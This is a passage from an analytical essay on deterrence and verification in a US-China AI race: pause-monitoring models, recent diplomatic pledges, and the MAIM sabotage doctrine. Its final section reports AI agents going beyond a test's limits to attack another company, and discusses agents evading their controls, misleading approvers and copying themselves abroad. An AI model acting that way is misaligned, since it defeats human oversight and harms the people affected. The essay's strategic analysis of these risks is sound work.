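The last two columns come from a game with assumed payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Compared with keeping the pause, a successful cheater gains 0.7 (G). One that is caught in time loses 1.5 (L), because the other country restarts and the race resumes. The break-even rate of detection, G/(G + L), is therefore 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

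Inspectors must reach that rate within the window. If discoveries arrive at random at a rate of m per month, the chance of at least one in w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which equals 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring also costs money, which limits how much of it the countries will accept. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and the model sets the cost of monitoring at 27m, where m is the monitoring rate. Neither country will agree to an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, which Gan gives as 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window in month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

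Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way.

| Change to the model | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

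Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. Gan assumes it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of keeping the agreement and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cheating is never worthwhile up to month 31.8. By then, too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

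These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model leaves out the security risk of transparency, which is the basis of Daley's objection. If inspections expose military secrets, the true cost of monitoring is higher than in the model, and the halved cost in the table is optimistic. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. But it leaves out the chance to renew an agreement repeatedly, which could make countries more willing to cooperate.

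The pause can hold even if inspectors catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time, but a government that cheated anyway would then succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to one in ten at the start of the pause would require monitoring six times as intensive, far more than either country would pay for. The pause therefore depends, like other kinds of deterrence, on governments weighing what they could gain and lose by cheating.

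The benefit of a successful breakout is also uncertain. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule, with far more effective research, and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack, before the leader reaches that level.

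The finding least dependent on the invented numbers is that the response window can shrink while the gap between the countries stays the same, as long as compute keeps growing. In the model, a pause that also stopped compute growth would stop the window from shrinking, though in practice better training methods would keep shortening it. This matters for long pauses, such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed from 2035 to 2040, which is more than three times as long as Gan's basic case can support.

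In Gan's model, a country that races alone runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 per cent and nothing else changed, racing alone would be worth less than a shared pause, and the game would become the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. So two governments with the same weapons and inspectors might face different games, depending on how dangerous their leaders believe superintelligence is.

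In the AI Futures scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With risks that high, the leader in Gan's game would rather let the follower win than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

### What governments and companies have promised

No agreement like the one in Gan's model exists. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ in that the White House refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, while Beijing refers to AI.

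US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing it could help with matched safety research, though Gan's version would also require each country to verify the other's effort.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi said more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account includes a way to verify compliance. A promise about how armed forces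 use AI is also harder to verify than a limit on training, because a commander can hand a decision from a person to an AI without building anything.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

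On 29 September Trump signed a separate accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor who sees a company's training plans could make it harder for that company to mislead its own government. But the accord gives foreign governments no such access, and it does not bind Chinese developers.

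Meanwhile the United States is trying to slow China's progress directly. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. In Gan's model such measures help the leader only slightly, since halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months.

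They may also make an agreement harder to reach. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that a country will not accept a plan that locks in its rival's lead. Their example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a pause that froze the present gap between it and the United States in much the same way.

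## Whether threats could restrain a reckless AI project

Governments that cannot agree on limits might still restrain each other by threatening to attack any AI project that goes too far. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

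*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with the only superintelligence might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger the rivals' survival, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. They could start by covertly disrupting training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would see little point in trying to build superintelligence alone.

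MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will want to sabotage reckless AI projects whatever anyone recommends. Governments could make this less dangerous by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack, escalating in small steps and allowing some inspection. They should also avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that would alarm rivals.

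Sabotage of this kind has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against North Korea's. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the American strikes, and an attack on data centres might similarly drive AI work into places that are harder to monitor.

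### Before and after the capability exists

Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and depends on weapons that survive it, whereas sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman point out that if a state's rivals could still deter it after it had built superintelligence, superintelligence would not have given it a decisive advantage.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the nuclear case. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of attacking. Striking first pays only if V is greater than

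(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D at 1,000 and I at 10, V must exceed about 122 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, and 9,100 to justify one with a 10 per cent chance. When both sides have forces that can survive a strike, each can therefore wait rather than strike first. The paper argues that the loser of a race to build human-level AI would have no such protection, because the winner would dominate it in every field.

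That conclusion depends on the winner being able to disarm everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that this would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviews the argument that nuclear command systems can be cut off from outside networks, and that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads usable. If so, ordinary deterrence would continue after the project succeeded, and rivals would have less reason to risk a war by attacking data centres.

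| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A stage of research that rivals consider too dangerous |
| When it must happen | After the attack, possibly much later | Before the project succeeds |
| What it depends on | Weapons that survive | Knowledge of the project and the means to stop it |
| What may weaken the threat | An enemy able to destroy or intercept the weapons | The success of the project itself |

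### Why the red line matters more

A state with secure nuclear forces does not have to decide how many enemy warheads are too many, because it can wait for an attack and then retaliate. A state that relies on sabotage has to decide when to act against a project that advances gradually. If China attacks an American AI project too early, it may start a war over harmless research, but if it waits too long, it may lose the ability to attack. The United States also has to know where to stop, because it has little reason to hold back if China might attack anyway.

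Hendrycks has suggested a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis doubts that rivals could use this line. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), he points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will usually also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they often improve the model considerably after training.

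The two sides also disagree about how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might happen too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If a rival needs ten weeks to notice and confirm a recursion and four more to stop it, a recursion that lasts six months leaves twelve weeks to spare, but one that lasts three weeks ends long before the rival has confirmed it. This is the same response window as in Gan's model of a pause, except that the rival must use it to attack instead of restarting its own research.

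Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have said, without specifying one, that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has brought down the American power grid. Rivals could also communicate their limits through minor sabotage before trying anything worse.

The power grid is a weaker precedent than it seems. A blackout is a distinct event, and the United States could take weeks to decide whether the attack had crossed the line and who was responsible, then punish the attacker. After weeks of deliberation about a recursion, it might be too late to stop it. A breach of an earlier limit, such as a cap on the number of chips in one place, would be easier to detect and leave more time to respond. Abecassis prefers limits of this kind, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections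 could support them. But such limits would also restrict much useful AI that has nothing to do with a bid for dominance.

### Seeing the project and stopping it

Even with an agreed red line, MAIM works only if four things are true:

1. Rivals see the project in time.
2. They can stop it.
3. The government behind the project believes that they will try.
4. That government would rather hold back than suffer the attack.

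Jason Ross Arnold disputes the first of these in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Foreign intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more than either. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. Research may also be spread across many laboratories, and spying to monitor a rival's progress can look much like stealing its secrets.

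An agency can also raise a false alarm. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence. Suppose that one large AI project in fifty is a real bid for superintelligence, and that an agency flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 5 per cent of the other projects. Only about 27 per cent of the flagged projects would be real bids, so if the agency's government attacked them all, nearly three attacks in four would hit a harmless project.

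Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce the danger. In 2025 they described security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which would make spying easy. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Weak security could solve this problem at first, since spies could gather the information without permission. But a government that fears sabotage will try to fix its security, and its rivals would then need inspections to know when to act.

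Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on large data centres, so destroying the data centres would not stop it. Eventually a developer might not need a large data centre to go beyond the present frontier.

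Hendrycks and Khoja stress that large AI projects are vulnerable today. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but that would take time and money away from research. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until governments have a deterrence system they can verify.

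A delay may be enough to prevent one state from getting a monopoly. If the leader is six months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months removes its lead. But the attacker may then be ahead, which would give the former leader the same reason to sabotage it. Sabotage could keep the two level for a while without preventing either from eventually building superintelligence.

### Believing the threat and giving way

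Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a state threatened with sabotage can deter it. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might expect them to do so. Governments also regard bombing a data centre as an outrage, while they see training an AI as normal.

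Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. They also intend their ladder of escalation to make the threat easier to believe, because a state can begin with attacks that governments already carry out against one another.

The most believable threats often involve the attacks least likely to work. Suppose the target thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to try a cyberattack, and that the attack would have a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project. The overall chance that a cyberattack stops the project is then 18 per cent. If a missile strike would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, but the target thinks its rival is only 10 per cent likely to launch one, the overall chance is 8 per cent.

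Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only way left to stop them. A state might then risk nuclear war by striking a data centre that it wrongly thought housed the most advanced model. They also note that a threat cannot deter anyone until every important decision-maker understands it. Still, they think deterrence deserves further study, because a race to build superintelligence could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

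Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the target to know who attacked it, since a project that breaks down is delayed in any case. They are right about the delay, but if rivals want to use small attacks to show where their red lines are, the target has to know who carried them out and why.

The last condition is that the target prefers restraint. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) see a basic weakness here. In a passage from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a government loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it successfully sabotaged. The sabotaged government resembles the cheater in Iklé's argument who is no worse off for being caught. If success is worth 100 and failure wastes only 5 in spending, the government has reason to try unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above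 95 per cent. If failure also brings wider attacks that do it 100 in damage, a chance above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably need these wider attacks, which are also the ones most likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. It could steer a developer away from the most dangerous methods and would force the developer to spend heavily on protection. If the developer's government also refused to talk, rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

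A weaker threat could deter a country from racing to build superintelligence if winning is worth less than is usually assumed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual case for racing with payoffs of 4 for a country that races alone and 3 for each country if both hold back. They reduce the 4 to 3 because rivals might steal the AI, or the winner might lose control of it. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, so even a modest threat could be enough to deter it. The numbers are only a ranking of the outcomes, however, and a government that expects to dominate the world would rank them differently.

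Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to work, assuming the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they succeed, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these figures imply about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work. The result is sensitive to his guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent.

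### Three kinds of reckless government

These objections mostly concern governments that weigh the threat correctly, but a reckless government may misjudge the threat or its own AI, or not weigh the consequences at all.

| The government | Could a threat restrain it? | Could an attack still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to win before anyone responds | Only if rivals change its mind about their speed | Yes, if it is wrong about the timing |
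| Wrongly thinks its AI is safe | Yes, if it believes the threat | Yes |
| Ignores consequences | No | Yes, but its reaction is hard to predict |

A government that expects to win first thinks a response is unlikely, and a larger threat would do little to change its mind. Katzke and Futerman write that a state could race without much risk of war if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, do not know about the project, or think they can win themselves. Rivals can try to show that none of these is true, for example by revealing that they have read the project's internal reports, but the developer would then know which leak to close.

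A threat can speed up a reckless AI project. If the developer thinks rivals will lose the ability to attack once the project succeeds, it has a reason to finish quickly, perhaps by cutting back on safety tests. The threat of nuclear retaliation does not usually create this deadline, because submarines that are safe from attack today will still be safe if a government waits another month.

The threat works better on a government that is wrong about its own AI, because it would lose its data centres whether or not the AI is safe. Suppose the government values success at 100 and being stopped at −50. If it sees no danger in its AI, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 67 per cent. If it recognised a 20 per cent risk of a disaster valued at −200, finishing the project would be worth only 40 on average, and a chance above 44 per cent would be enough. Overconfidence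 therefore makes this government harder to deter, but a credible threat could still deter it. Safety warnings alone might not, especially if they came from a rival it suspected of wanting to catch up.

It is unclear whether a long period of deterrence would make AI safer overall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems. But governments might use that time to build AIs designed to police and overpower their rivals, which could encourage the AIs to seek power.

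No threat will restrain a government that ignores consequences, but sabotage can physically stop its AI project. This gives sabotage one advantage over nuclear retaliation, which comes too late to save the victims of a ruler who has launched an attack in a rage. Destroying a reckless ruler's AI project before it is finished might prevent the disaster. But such sabotage is preventive war rather than deterrence, and a ruler who has nuclear weapons may respond by using them, again without weighing the consequences.

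### Making an attack less necessary

Other researchers want to give rivals less reason to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War and calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient.

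MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to attack, so making them more resilient partly conflicts with it. Bomber bases that could survive an attack made the Cold War safer because the bombers' purpose was to retaliate. An AI project that can survive sabotage may leave a rival to choose between launching a larger attack and accepting whatever the project produces. Protecting a country's nuclear command from a rival's AI is easier to justify, because it makes losing the AI race less dangerous.

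A leading state could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. Delaney describes a version in which an American AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build an AI without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. The United States would also have to prove to China that the rule was in the finished system and that nobody could remove it.

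### When an AI acts outside its instructions

A government might be careful and sincere and still lose control of its AI. The nuclear parallel is unauthorised use. In both cases, the people in charge may intend no harm, and deterring them does not remove the danger. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents at the company went beyond the limits of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

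The parallel has led some researchers to look for an AI counterpart to the locks on nuclear warheads. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding that used the history of American nuclear safety cooperation with other countries to judge proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI". Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. An American laboratory with a reliable way to shut down its AI might hesitate to explain it to a Chinese one, even though sharing it would make both countries safer.

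It is also easier to lock a warhead than an AI agent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear weapons are inert and cannot launch themselves. A warhead's lock therefore only has to stop people. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and one that is good at finding faults in software might find a way around its controls. Requiring two officers to approve its actions would not help if it could act without asking them or mislead them about what they were approving.

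Threats against a state have little effect on its AI once the AI has escaped. A state that fears retaliation may spend more on controls beforehand, just as it may guard its warheads better if it knows others will hold it responsible for an unauthorised launch. But after the AI has copied itself to computers in other countries, bombing the developer's data centres destroys only some of the copies. The AI may not value anything that belongs to the state, so punishing the state may give it no reason to stop.

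Rivals would also have to decide whether the loss of control was real. A government could order an attack and blame its AI, or it could truthfully report that it had lost control and not be believed. Wildeford and Delaney warn that it might be impossible to trace an attack by AI systems with no clear operator. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 could help, much as the direct line between Washington and Moscow was meant to help after an accidental launch. If the loss of control is real, retaliation could make matters worse, because the developer's engineers may be best able to find the AI and shut it down.
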